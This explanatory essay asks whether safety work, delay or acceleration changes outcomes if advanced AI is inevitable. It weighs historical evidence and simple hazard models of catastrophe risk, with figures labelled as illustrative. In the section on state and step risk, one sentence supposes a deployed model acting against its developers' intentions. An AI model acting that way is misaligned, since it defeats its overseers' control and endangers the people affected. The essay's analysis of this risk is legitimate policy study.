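# Does safety work or acceleration make a difference if AI progress is inevitable?

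## What does it mean to treat AI progress as inevitable?

To treat AI progress as inevitable is to believe that someone will build advanced artificial intelligence whatever any one person, company or country decides. "Advanced" usually means artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or surpasses human intelligence across a wide range of tasks, or superintelligence, a system well beyond that level. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace the idea to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who asserted in 1983 that a "singularity", a break in history brought on by accelerating technology, was certain to come. Vinge was more confident that it would happen than he was about the technical steps that would lead to it.

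Today the claim often comes from people who run AI companies. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the New York Times in 2019 that "Technology happens because it is possible". *Human level AI is not inevitable* (2025), in the newsletter Obsolete, treats this remark as a Silicon Valley mantra. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, calls progress in the underlying technology "inexorable". According to Obsolete, Altman and the heads of the other top laboratories also think there is a real possibility that AI will cause human extinction.

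A researcher who holds both beliefs may conclude that refusing to work on AI changes nothing. A company may conclude that it should build first and build carefully, and a government may conclude that regulation would only mean someone else develops the technology. Whether any of these conclusions follows depends on what exactly is inevitable.

### Four claims that share one word

The mildest claim is that AI of a given level will arrive eventually, without specifying when or who will build it. Fisher and Severini distinguish a strong version, in which the transformation is certain, from a weak version, in which it is likely. Their example of the weak version is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who says arrival depends on current trends in technology continuing and on superintelligence being technically feasible.

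Saying when AI progress will happen is a stronger claim than saying that it will happen. The inventor Ray Kurzweil places the Singularity in the mid-2040s by extending an exponential curve of technological progress. The historian Henry Adams, who started from the doubling rate of coal extraction, predicted in 1909 that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Such a date can be an ordinary forecast, based partly on what people will probably do. It becomes a claim of inevitability only if the forecaster adds that nothing people do could change it.

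Other writers treat the order in which technologies arrive as fixed, but not the timing. In *The future of AI is already written*, an essay for the automation company Mechanize, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order". They write that bans and barriers "only delay the inevitable", which concedes that delay is possible.

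The most sweeping claim is that the outcome for humanity, good or bad, is already fixed. Kurzweil calls the Singularity our "destiny", and Fisher and Severini quote Altman describing a future that is both "unimaginably great" and "unstoppable". In *Technocalvinism* (2025), a reply to Mechanize, Luke Drago compares technological fatalism to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born whether they will go to heaven or hell.

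A person can accept one of these claims and reject the rest. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei accepts that AI will arrive but denies that the order of its development or its consequences are fixed: "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it."

### Terms and accounting

Four terms make it possible to say what effort achieves under each claim.

*Counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happens if an actor does something and what would have happened otherwise. If a driver gives a friend a lift to the station, but a bus would have got her there ten minutes later, the driver's counterfactual impact is only that she arrives ten minutes sooner.

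*Marginal value* is the value of one more unit of effort, given the effort already being made. For example, a household gains a great deal from its first smoke alarm but almost nothing from its seventh.

*Safety work* is research and engineering meant to lower the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe. It is like the load test that engineers run on a bridge before opening it to traffic.

*Acceleration* is anything that makes AI reach a given level of capability sooner. More chips, more money or a better training method can do this, just as a second construction crew can get the same bridge open in May instead of September.

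A short formula connects safety work and acceleration:

U = (1 − P(T,S)) · V(T)

U is the expected value of advanced AI, T is the date it arrives, and S is the amount of safety work done by then. P is the probability of catastrophe, which depends on T and S. V is the value of the cures, wealth and other benefits that follow if no catastrophe occurs. V depends on T because some people who could have enjoyed these benefits will miss them if they come later. For simplicity, the formula counts every catastrophe as worth zero, though some would be worse than others.

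The economist Li Gan (2026) uses a formula of the same form in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* to model competition among frontier companies, which develop the most capable AI systems. Gan's model multiplies the chance of survival by a payoff that loses 0.25% of its value for each month of delay. That payoff is the companies' own commercial stake, whereas V in the formula above covers everyone who gains from AI, so Gan's numbers do not transfer directly.

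Both versions calculate the probability of catastrophe from a hazard, the rate at which catastrophe occurs given that it has not yet occurred. Summing the hazard over time gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability is P = 1 − e^(−H). In Gan's example, a hazard of 1% a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. H is useful because hazards from different periods or sources can simply be added, unlike probabilities.

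An actor can raise U by adding safety work, which lowers P without changing the date. A later date can also raise U if the extra time lowers P enough to make up for the delay in benefits. An earlier date raises U if the gain in V outweighs any rise in P.

A later date can either raise or lower risk. In Gan's model, a slower approach gives researchers more time to learn how to make each new level of capability safe, but it also lengthens the world's exposure to dangerous systems at each level. If researchers learn nothing useful in the extra time, delay increases the risk. A small literature weighs the safety gained by waiting against the hazard of waiting; *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites papers on this by Binder (2021) and Bostrom (2026).

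Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of catastrophe on the present course is 20% and that V is 100 units. The cumulative hazard H is then −ln(0.8) = 0.223, and U is 80. A second period with the same hazard would raise H to 0.446 and the probability of catastrophe to 36%, not 40%, because the second period adds risk only if there was no catastrophe in the first.

The 20%, which is not an estimate, is higher than the median view of surveyed machine-learning researchers, which *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Katja Grace, 2022) reported as 5–10%. It is lower than the 25% and 75% that Gan uses as scenarios for an unrestrained race.

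On these assumed figures, safety work that cuts P from 20% to 19% raises U from 80 to 81. A delay that cuts P by the same amount but also cuts V by 1% raises U only to about 80.2. Acceleration that adds 1% to V raises U to 80.8 if P stays at 20%, but lowers it to about 79.8 if P rises to 21%. The ranking of these options therefore depends on how P and V respond to time and effort, which we can't infer from the word "inevitable".

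### What each claim leaves open

If the outcome for humanity is fixed, U is a constant, and no safety work, pause or faster chip can raise it. The claim undermines the case for acceleration as much as the case for protest, and few people who make it act on it. Drago points out that Marx called the proletarian revolution a law of history and still wrote a pamphlet to start one, and that Calvin preached incessantly to people whose fate he thought God had already decided. Someone who believes in inevitability might reply that the good outcome will happen *because* people work for it. That is a sensible position, but it is a prediction about what people will do, and it gives up the idea that the outcome is fixed whatever they do.

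If only the date is fixed, no one can change T, so advocates of a pause are wasting their time, and so are the engineers and investors who hope to bring AI forward. Safety work can still make a difference, because S can grow before that date. A company might object that it still has reason to move fast, so that it is the one that builds the system. But its speed would not bring the benefits to the world any sooner, so the public case for that speed has to be that the company would build more safely than its rivals.

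The view that AI advances come in a fixed order is harder to classify, because its implications depend on how strictly one reads it. Read literally, it includes safety techniques in that order, so people could speed up or slow down the whole sequence without changing how much safety work is done by the time dangerous systems appear. Slowing down would then leave people no better prepared.

However, Barnett and colleagues describe only a rough order, which leaves room for the changes in timing that matter most here. Amodei's example is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model. In 2025 he expected it to become a reliable way to diagnose problems within five to ten years, and thought that very powerful AI could come as soon as 2026 or 2027. A shift of a few years could change which comes first, and so decide whether developers can inspect such a system before they release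 it, even though so small a shift would not show up in a history of technology that spans centuries. Drago makes the same point about cybersecurity, arguing that nobody has to build stronger cyberattacks in order to build stronger cyberdefences.

The most widely held claim is that AI will arrive eventually. It rules out less than the other claims do, since it leaves open when AI arrives, who builds it and how much safety work is done. Even so, people often argue as if it settled whether safety work or acceleration makes a difference. Grace describes a habit among people worried about AI risk of treating any delay that cannot last forever as "essentially zero time". The formula counts a three-year delay in full, and how much the delay is worth depends on what happens to P and V in the meantime.

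Borretti's *On Inevitability* (2026) criticizes the opposite inference, from "eventually" to "now". He argues that "inevitable" covers the entire future of humanity, a timescale on which almost anything will happen. Humans may not be the dominant intelligence in the universe a million years from now, but that is no reason to build superintelligence today, just as the certainty of death is no reason to die this afternoon. He proposes that people who use the word attach a number of years to it, so that "5-inevitable" means inevitable within five years. This makes the claim definite enough to dispute, and Borretti disputes it, arguing that very few companies and people can advance the frontier at all.

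His analogy is weakened by the fact that death is bad. Moving from "inevitable" to "the sooner the better" looks more reasonable when the inevitable thing is good, like a cure. A patient who is certain to receive a cure someday would like it today, but that is because it cures, and the patient would want it just as much if its arrival were in doubt. The certainty adds nothing to the case for hurry, and the same is true of AI. Barnett and colleagues seem to recognise this, since they argue separately that full automation is desirable, citing medical advances that could extend billions of lives. That argument is about V, and a reader can accept or reject it without any view on inevitability. Likewise, Borretti's conclusion that the world must prevent superintelligence needs his further premise that superintelligence leads to ruin.

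*The inevitability fetish*, by the Substack writer jodi7768, separates three claims: that nobody can stop AI, that nobody should stop it, and that everyone should extend it as fast as possible. Only the first is about inevitability. People skip steps when they go from it to the other two, which are value judgments.

Drago taunts that people who truly believe their cause is inevitable have no need to work for it. The taunt works against someone who thinks the date is fixed, but not against Mechanize, which says openly in its essay that the choice is whether to hasten the technology or wait for others to do so. It is coherent to hurry along something that would come anyway, but doing so assumes that effort can move the date. If some people's work can bring AI forward, then withholding or obstructing that work can in principle delay it. Unless someone gives a reason to treat them differently,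 acceleration and delay are either both possible or both futile.

One way to treat AI progress as inevitable is to believe that developers can speed it up but not slow it down. Obsolete quotes a version of this view from the manifesto of effective accelerationism, a Silicon Valley movement that wants technology to advance as fast as it can: "the ratchet of progress only ever turns in one direction." On this view, rivals make up for any developer who slows down, while a developer who speeds up adds to the total. Something like this could be true, but it needs evidence about how much of a missing developer's work others would do and how they react when someone pulls ahead. A person can be sure that AI will arrive one day without knowing whether progress works this way.

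Believing that AI progress is inevitable can also help make it so. Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was and raced to build it first. Borretti describes an executive who is sure that superintelligence is coming soon and concludes that their company must build it first, and a security official who concludes that their country must beat China to it. Each then gives other developers and governments more reason to think the same.

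## How good is the evidence that AI progress is inevitable?

The best evidence for inevitability comes from the history of technology. Inventors often create the same device independently within months of each other, and governments that ban a useful invention often fail to keep it out. In an essay for Mechanize, Barnett and colleagues build on both observations to conclude that physical constraints and economic incentives have already roughly determined what humanity will develop. They infer that AI will eventually do whole jobs without human help, and that nobody can limit it to being a tool for human workers.

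### The case for inevitability

Most technologies depend on earlier ones. People had to learn to grind lenses before they could build a telescope, and to generate electricity before they could build an electric lamp. Barnett and colleagues call this web of dependencies the "tech tree", a term familiar from the strategy game *Civilization*, whose players unlock inventions in sequence. They think people discover the tech tree rather than design it.

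Their main evidence is simultaneous invention. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same electrolytic method of smelting aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day, 14 February 1876.

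In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Robert Merton, another sociologist, later called multiple discovery "the dominant pattern rather than a subsidiary one", and thought that the discoveries that needed explaining were those made only once. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) cites the electric railway, which at least six men claimed to have invented. He reasons that if history started over, very similar inventions would appear in a very similar order.

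Barnett and colleagues find the same convergence in whole societies. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, their civilization had developed separately from his for more than 10,000 years. Yet both civilizations had irrigated fields, cities on rectangular grids, currency, the concept of zero, tax officials and standing armies. They compare this to the eyes of vertebrates and octopuses, which evolved separately but have much the same parts.

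The remaining evidence concerns attempts to resist technology. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition and promoted a chip with a built-in back door for the authorities, but the policy collapsed within five years as encryption software spread online. Barnett and colleagues infer that bans fail whenever a technology gives its users a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage. They expect AI to give such an advantage because a machine can in principle perform any task. A better vacuum still needs a cleaner to use it, but a factory could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. A country that refused such machines would soon fall far behind other countries.

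Nick Bostrom states the general idea more cautiously in *Superintelligence* (2014). His technological completion conjecture is that if scientific and technological effort does not effectively cease, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture concerns capabilities rather than particular devices and, like the mildest claim of inevitability, leaves the timing open.

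### What simultaneous invention can show

Ogburn and Thomas counted inventions that several people made independently, but their list can't show how common such cases are because it leaves out inventions that only one person made. The count also depends on how loosely an invention is described, since "an electric railway" has more inventors than any particular motor or track. Merton argued that such lists can also undercount, because a scientist who learns that a rival has published usually drops the project and leaves no record, making many discoveries look solitary. He may have been right, but that would also mean that a list of known cases can't give the true rate.

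Even if nearly every invention had several inventors, it would not follow that the field they worked in was inevitable. Suppose five teams are working independently on the same invention. Each would need ten years on average if it were alone, and its chance of success is the same every month. The average wait for the first success is 10 ÷ 5 = 2 years. If one team quits, the average wait becomes 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5 years, which is six months longer. If two teams finished close together, a historian can fairly conclude that neither was indispensable.

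But if four of the five quit, the wait rises to ten years, and if all five quit, the invention does not come at all. The near-tie in the historical record does not show the effect of these larger withdrawals, because they did not happen. Hall and Héroult could each have replaced the other in 1886, but both depended on electrical generators and decades of chemistry that neither could have replaced.

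Short delays can also add up. Suppose the field needs 20 such inventions, each of which has to wait for the one before. The sequence takes 40 years on average with five teams at every stage, and 50 years with four. Losing a fifth of the teams throughout therefore delays the last invention by a decade, although losing one team at a single step delays it by only six months. The figures are invented, and assuming that the teams work independently is generous, since real teams read each other's papers and hire each other's staff. Still, the example shows how a large group of people can matter a great deal to a field even if each of them has almost no effect on any one invention.

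The essay's example from AI has the same limitation. Barnett and colleagues infer from the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, that enough computing power to train a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and they note that OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. This is good evidence that developers quickly use the computing power they can get, but weaker evidence about why the computing power and the developers existed. Chipmakers expand when customers buy, and the customers for AI chips had decided that large neural networks were worth a great deal of money.

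Drago emphasizes these earlier decisions. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, though keeping it secret might have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, with a billion dollars from donors who expected no return. It later released ChatGPT, although most people at the company did not expect it to succeed. Drago believes choices like these brought general AI decades closer. He offers no way to check that figure, and other companies might have made similar choices a few years later. But the two-year gap before GPT-4 does not refute his claim, because it began only after those choices had created an industry.

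### How alike were isolated societies?

The comparison between the Aztecs and the Spanish tests more than a single invention, since neither society could borrow from the other. But Spain had taken the number zero from India by way of the Arab world, along with much else, so the comparison is really between the two hemispheres, which is a very small sample.

Barnett and colleagues include the wheel among the inventions that separate civilizations made independently. Drago replies that the peoples of Mesoamerica knew the wheel and put it on children's toys, but had no carts, wagons or potter's wheels. They did have roads. The Maya built raised limestone causeways, often ten to twelve feet wide, one of which ran for more than sixty miles. Historians often explain the missing carts by the lack of draught animals. Drago objects that people can push wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but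 loaded cargo onto the animals' backs.

He also gives examples of lost knowledge. Greek craftsmen built a geared astronomical calculator in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the 14th century AD. Builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two millennia. In *No True Scotland*, a critic of the tech-tree picture points to Cahokia, a city in what is now Illinois that dominated its region and had an elaborate hierarchy but no writing system. The critic accepts that recent, industrial societies may be a better guide to the present, but sees no defensible rule for excluding the older cases.

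Defenders of inevitability can point out that wheels, writing and good concrete did eventually reach all these places, though often because outsiders brought them, and after very long gaps. Smiths in the Near East had been working iron for some 2,700 years when Cortés landed, and the Aztecs still had none. If convergence can take that long, societies may still acquire a given technology centuries apart, and acquire technologies in very different orders. Drago objects that no observation could count against the theory if its defenders can always wait longer. That is a fair objection to a claim about dates, but a weaker one to the claim that useful technologies arrive eventually, which is hard to refute by its nature.

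### Technologies that people held back

Grace's 2022 essay argues against the assumption that slowing AI down is not even worth considering. She thinks people who work on AI are prepared to try to create something like a god, yet give up on slowing down because coordinating people seems hard. She argues that people restrain valuable technologies quite often, usually for safety reasons and without much drama.

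Many of Grace's examples come from medical research. In the 1970s, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, after some children vaccinated in an earlier trial developed rheumatic fever. The ban lasted until the 2000s, although Grace estimates that strep A kills about 500,000 people a year. Other countries could run their own trials, but no vaccine reached the market from them either. The US ban may have discouraged work elsewhere. But the scientific problem is also hard, and lifting the ban did not quickly produce a vaccine, so the ban does not explain the whole delay.

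Human cloning is a clearer case of restraint. Scottish scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys, which removed much of the doubt about whether the method could work in primates. Many countries ban reproductive cloning, most scientists disapprove of it, and nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned human. Barnett and colleagues accept that this looks like a real counterexample, but respond that cloning would take decades or centuries to give a country any competitive advantage, and that only about one human generation has passed since it became feasible. Their first point is strong, because a cloned genius would need about twenty-five years to become useful, while a company can sell a new AI model the week it is finished. With the second, they concede that restraint has lasted for a generation, which would be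 a very long time in AI.

American utilities began building almost no new nuclear reactors between the late 1970s and 2013. High costs, stricter regulation and public fear after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl all contributed. France came to generate most of its electricity from nuclear power, so the restraint was never worldwide. Barnett and colleagues argue that nuclear power was easy to give up because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric dams could do the same job at a similar price. They think nuclear weapons are the right analogy for AI, because nothing else offers a comparable military advantage, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread.

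The comparison with nuclear weapons only partly supports the claim that AI progress is inevitable. The first nuclear powers built the bomb, and nobody has persuaded them to give it up. But eighty years later only nine states have nuclear weapons, though dozens have the industry and scientists to make them. This history is strong evidence that rivals will not all forgo a decisive weapon, but it is also evidence that treaties, inspections and threats can keep most countries from building one for several generations.

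Most of the failed bans in the essay were not attempts to stop a technology. British governments wanted their own factories to have the new machines and foreign factories to go without them. American officials wanted strong encryption for themselves and a way into everyone else's. Catholic monarchs licensed and censored printers to control what they printed. These cases show that a leader finds it hard to keep a useful technology to itself. They don't show what happens when the leader declines to develop it, because that didn't happen in any of them.

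### When competition makes a technology hard to refuse

Drago notices that the essay's claim narrows. At first, the claim is that technologies emerge almost spontaneously once their prerequisites exist. After the discussion of nuclear power and cloning, it is that only technologies with a decisive advantage are sure to emerge. Drago thinks the narrower claim is unfalsifiable, because whenever people hold a technology back, its absence counts as proof that it had no decisive advantage.

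We can avoid this problem by judging a technology's advantage before looking at what happened. Political scientist Allan Dafoe's 2015 theory of military–economic adaptationism makes this possible. In this theory, when states or firms compete hard, those that adopt a more effective technology grow richer or win wars, while the others copy them, shrink or disappear. Individuals can still refuse the technology, but societies that refuse it lose influence over the world as time passes. This selection among competitors makes technology appear to follow a fixed path.

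The theory also explains why historians keep disagreeing about whether technology drives society. Dafoe thinks both sides can be right at different scales. Someone who studies a single laboratory or ministry sees people arguing, hesitating and choosing between designs. Over a few centuries and several continents, most of those choices cancel out and the effect of competition remains.

Competition should therefore make refusal hard when a technology offers large profits or military power, and soon. Cost and ease of detection matter too, because they determine how many competitors can try and whether the others will notice. A rough rating of the cases on these points looks like this:

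| Technology | Profit | Military value | Cost to a newcomer | Ease of detection | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Small and slow | Small | Moderate | Hard in the laboratory, easier after a birth | No credible report of a birth in about a generation |
| Strep A vaccine | Moderate | Small | High | Easy, since sellers need trials and licences | US bar on human trials for about 30 years |
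| Nuclear power | Moderate, with close substitutes | Small for electricity alone | Very high | Easy | Long slowdown in the US, expansion in France |
| Textile machinery | Large | Indirect | Moderate | Hard, since a drawing fits in a trunk | Spread abroad despite the export ban |
| Strong encryption | Large | Large | Close to zero | Very hard | US policy collapsed within five years |
| Nuclear weapons | None | Very large | Very high | Fairly easy, through fuel plants and tests | Nine states have them |
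| Advanced AI | Very large | Large | Very high to lead, much lower to copy | Easy for big data centres, hard for copied models and methods | Undecided |

Seven cases are too few for statistics, and people chose most of them because they supported one side of the argument. The sample probably also leaves out many cases of restraint, since technologies that nobody built leave historians little to find. The pattern still fits Dafoe's account fairly well. Cloning, where the reward for defecting is small, has had the longest restraint without a large defector. Restraint failed almost at once where the reward was large, a newcomer's costs were low and defection was hard to detect, as with encryption. Nuclear weapons are in between, because the reward is enormous but making them takes enormous factories, and only a few countries have them.

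AI resembles nuclear weapons in how much there is to gain and how expensive it is to reach the frontier. Training the most capable models takes very large numbers of specialized chips and a great deal of electricity, which other governments can look for. Once a model is trained, though, a thief can copy it as easily as encryption software, and anyone can reuse a published method. AI is also much more profitable than nuclear weapons, which no company could sell to the public. These features make a permanent and universal refusal of AI unlikely, but they do not rule out a delay, particularly in the expensive work at the frontier.

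Drago thinks the most dangerous forms of AI may also have a substitute, as coal did in renewable energy. Governments subsidized solar and wind power when they were too expensive to compete, and costs fell as manufacturers gained experience. He hopes investors can do the same for AI that helps people with their work instead of replacing them. If such AI were nearly as productive, there would be less to gain from building fully autonomous systems, and refusing them would be easier. Barnett and colleagues use the example of cleaning robots to argue that it won't be. Neither side can yet point to an economy that has tried both, and the answer may differ between cleaning rooms, where a human helper is mostly an added cost, and medicine, where patients may want one.

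### How to read the record

History could support a stronger claim if progress followed a law that people could use to predict its course. Fisher and Severini examine the attempts to find such a law and conclude that the disagreement is mostly about how to interpret history, and that technical knowledge of AI matters less to it than either side thinks.

They illustrate this with a long dispute between Ray Kurzweil and Theodore Modis, whose early measurements of complexity Kurzweil used. Kurzweil accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve, growing quickly and then leveling off. But he argues that each technology gives way to a steeper successor, so overall progress continues to grow exponentially. Modis thinks overall progress follows one big S-curve and that humanity may be near the middle of it. The early half of an S-curve looks much like an exponential, so the same past fits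 both theories, and the choice between them rests on something other than the data.

Neither kind of curve has predicted well enough to justify certainty. Henry Adams's extrapolation from coal reached its endpoint in 2025. Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption in the early 2000s and expected adoption to level off at about 72% of the population, but Fisher and Severini report that US internet use was around 92% and still rising when they wrote.

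*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) estimates that research productivity halves about every 13 years. Fisher and Severini cite this as a reason to doubt that progress will keep accelerating. AI that does research could overturn the estimate, so it isn't a ceiling on progress. But if each advance takes more effort than the last, progress follows a smooth upward curve only because people keep deciding to spend more on it, and an investor who extrapolates the curve is predicting that they will continue to do so.

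Expert surveys, which Bostrom used in *Superintelligence* instead of Kurzweil's law, are also questionable evidence. Fisher and Severini point out that people who believe in human-level AI are more likely to answer questions about when it will arrive. They add that the surveys' response rate was only 31%, and that about 68% of those who answered came from conferences run by the pollsters. The experts may also have based their views on the same exponential reading of history that Bostrom wanted to avoid.

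According to one argument, anyone who is certain that AI will transform society must also be certain that intelligence does not require biology, that long-run historical patterns will persist, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. This standard is too demanding for the claim that such AI will *eventually* arrive, since steady growth would also produce it, only later. The standard is reasonable for anyone who claims to know when it will arrive.

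### Which claim does the evidence support?

There is good evidence that advanced AI will arrive eventually, if it is technically feasible and civilization keeps doing research. Simultaneous invention makes it unlikely that its arrival depends on any one genius or company. Dafoe's mechanism explains why rivals would not all give up such a valuable technology forever, and the history of restraint contains no clear case in which they did. This is not proof, because no earlier technology gave all the competitors reason to fear that it might kill them too.

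The evidence that technologies arrive in a fixed order is much weaker. Some have to come before others, as lenses came before telescopes, but the order of the rest can vary a lot, as the history of the wheel and the long absence of iron from the Americas show. The historical record is also too coarse to measure differences of a few years, which could determine whether interpretability is ready in time.

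Almost nothing supports the claim that AI advances will arrive on a fixed date, and most of the evidence is against it. Regulators, scientists and voters have delayed other technologies for years or decades.

The history of invention is weak evidence about whether the outcome for humanity is fixed, because it covers which technologies people built, not how well they coped with them. In *Water Above the Ocean*, a self-described technodeterminist uses the end of the British Empire to argue that an inevitable change can go well or badly. Britain was too small to govern its colonies forever, so America, Canada, Australia and India were all going to become independent. Canada and Australia did so gradually and peacefully. In India, independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands.

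## If AI arrives anyway, what does its date change?

An AI system that arrives in 2031 instead of 2030 may be the same, but the world will have changed. Researchers will have had another year to learn how to control it. People will also have faced another year of other risks, factories will have made another year's worth of chips, and a less careful company may have taken the lead. A delay makes catastrophe less likely only if the extra knowledge reduces the risk by more than the other changes increase it.

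### State risk and step risk

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of risk. A *state risk* comes from being in a dangerous condition, so it grows for as long as the condition lasts. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to strike the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A *step risk* comes from making a transition, and is the same however long the transition takes. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Postponing the test by three months would not have changed that risk unless they used the time to check their calculations.

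AI carries both state risk and step risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, treats having a model in use as a state risk, since every further month gives it more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, is a step risk. If developers take longer to pass through the same levels of capability, they add months of state risk and leave the step risk unchanged.

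For illustration, take again the assumed 20% chance of catastrophe, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.223, and suppose that nobody learns anything about safety along the way. The probability of catastrophe then depends on speed as follows:

| Assumed source of the hazard | Half the time | Planned time | Twice the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All state risk | 10.6% | 20% | 36% |
| Half state risk, half step risk | 15.4% | 20% | 28.4% |
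| All step risk | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Going slower doesn't help in any row. Delay can help only if people learn something useful in the extra time, or if rushing makes each step more dangerous.

Bostrom thought the risks that build up while the world waits for advanced AI (state risks) were low compared with the risk of creating it (a step risk). According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 27*, this was a large part of why he thought fast progress in computer hardware was undesirable. If he was right about the risks, it makes sense to use the time before advanced AI to prepare for its creation.

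### What a year of delay does

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) describes that preparation simply in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*. A developer's *capability frontier* is the most powerful AI it has built so far. Its *safety range* extends up to the most powerful AI it can build and use safely. The developer is in trouble if the frontier moves beyond the safety range.

Carlsmith's next essay, *AI for AI safety*, lists the abilities that can keep the frontier within the safety range. Safety progress extends the range, developers use risk evaluation to see how close the frontier is to the range's limit, and restraint holds the frontier back. A delay is only a form of restraint. If nobody does useful safety work in the extra year, the frontier will still leave the safety range, but a year later.

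In Gan's model, safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S. The hazard in any month is the state risk of the current AI model plus the step risk of the current progress, all multiplied by e^(−S), so adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard. What researchers learn before developers reach a given level of capability protects people at that level and every later one, so a year of learning at the start lowers all later hazard.

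Suppose, for illustration, that a year's delay adds 0.4 to S, which multiplies the remaining hazard by e^(−0.4), or 0.67. Suppose also that the extra year adds 0.02 of hazard from existing AI systems and other dangers. The cumulative hazard becomes 0.223 × 0.67 + 0.02 = 0.170, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 20% to about 15.6%. If safety research achieves nothing in that year, the hazard is 0.223 + 0.02 = 0.243 and the probability rises to about 21.6%.

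On these assumed figures, the year of delay reduces the probability if research removes more than about 9% of the remaining hazard. That threshold is low, but it leaves out what people lose when cures and other benefits come later. Further years help less and less. If each one removed the same share of the remaining hazard and added the same risk from waiting, the probability would be 13.1% after two years, 11.9% after three and 11.8% after four, and the fifth year would raise it again. By then little hazard is left for new knowledge to remove, while waiting still adds 0.02 a year. Better knowledge might also make waiting safer, in which case a longer delay would continue to help.

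The gain from a delay also depends on who is ahead when it ends. If the careful developers wait and a less careful one overtakes them, every later step may be more dangerous. If the total hazard rose by about a third, the assumed probability would return to 20%.

Some ways of slowing AI progress add more risk than others if safety research fails. Gan models an 18-month period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Cutting capability research from 50% to 7.7% of a company's computing power stretches the period to 30 months. If safety research achieves nothing, this slowdown adds 5.4 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe.

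Another proposal, in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, would make companies wait perhaps nine months after training a model before using it for AI research. Gan tests a much longer wait of 21 months, which also delays progress by up to a year. The 21-month wait adds 16.8 points if research achieves nothing, because it slows developers most near the end, when the models already in use are most dangerous.

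These figures illustrate the mechanism but don't establish how large the real effect would be. In Gan's scenario, a year's pause at the start reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, but both percentages are judgments from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Gan chose the productivity of safety research to make the model fit them. As he says, nobody has measured how much hazard such research removes. His fitted value implies that a year of ordinary safety research removes 64% of later hazard, about twice what the example above assumes.

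### When faster growth lowers risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) make a serious economic argument for going faster in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They assume at first that the yearly hazard depends only on the current level of technology. The cumulative hazard is then the yearly hazard at each level multiplied by the years spent there, summed over all levels. Faster progress shortens the time spent at every level, so it lowers the total, even if it brings dangerous levels sooner and raises the hazard over the next few years.

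The argument requires that technology eventually makes the world very safe. If the yearly hazard never falls towards zero, a catastrophe is eventually certain, and speed makes no difference to whether it happens. But if technology will make the world safe, stopping progress forever is the worst choice, because the world would face today's hazard every year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly hazard might fall, but people would live through the nuclear standoffs of the 20th century again.

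They also give a reason to expect risk to fall eventually. As people grow richer, each extra purchase adds less to their lives, and they value their lives more relative to what they could buy. They should therefore become willing to give up more consumption for protection. The hazard rises while society is poor enough to accept it, then falls. The paper calls this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that economists have proposed for pollution. In an earlier version of the argument, summarized in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), faster growth brings larger annual risks but for fewer years. In the 2024 model, long-term survival is possible only if the value of extra consumption declines quickly enough.

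The benefit can be modest. In one simulation, where the hazard today is about 0.1% a year and the chance of long-term survival is 65%, a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. The 0.1% hazard is also a twentieth of the loss from a year of waiting in the example above, so ordinary background danger would add little to the harm of a short delay.

For step risk, the effect of speed depends on how the danger of experiments changes when people hurry. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the yearly hazard proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). Doubling the speed then multiplies the cumulative hazard by 2^(ζ−1):

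- If ζ is 0, the hazard per year does not depend on speed, and doubling the speed halves the total.
- If ζ is 1, each step carries the same danger at any speed, so the total does not change.
- If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total, because haste makes every step more dangerous.

A well-run society would respond to faster progress with more protection, so in their model acceleration can lower risk even when ζ is somewhat above 1. They warn that the model exaggerates this effect because it treats safety measures as able to cover many experiments at once. Testing sewage for new pathogens does this, but safety equipment that every laboratory has to buy for itself protects only that laboratory's experiments.

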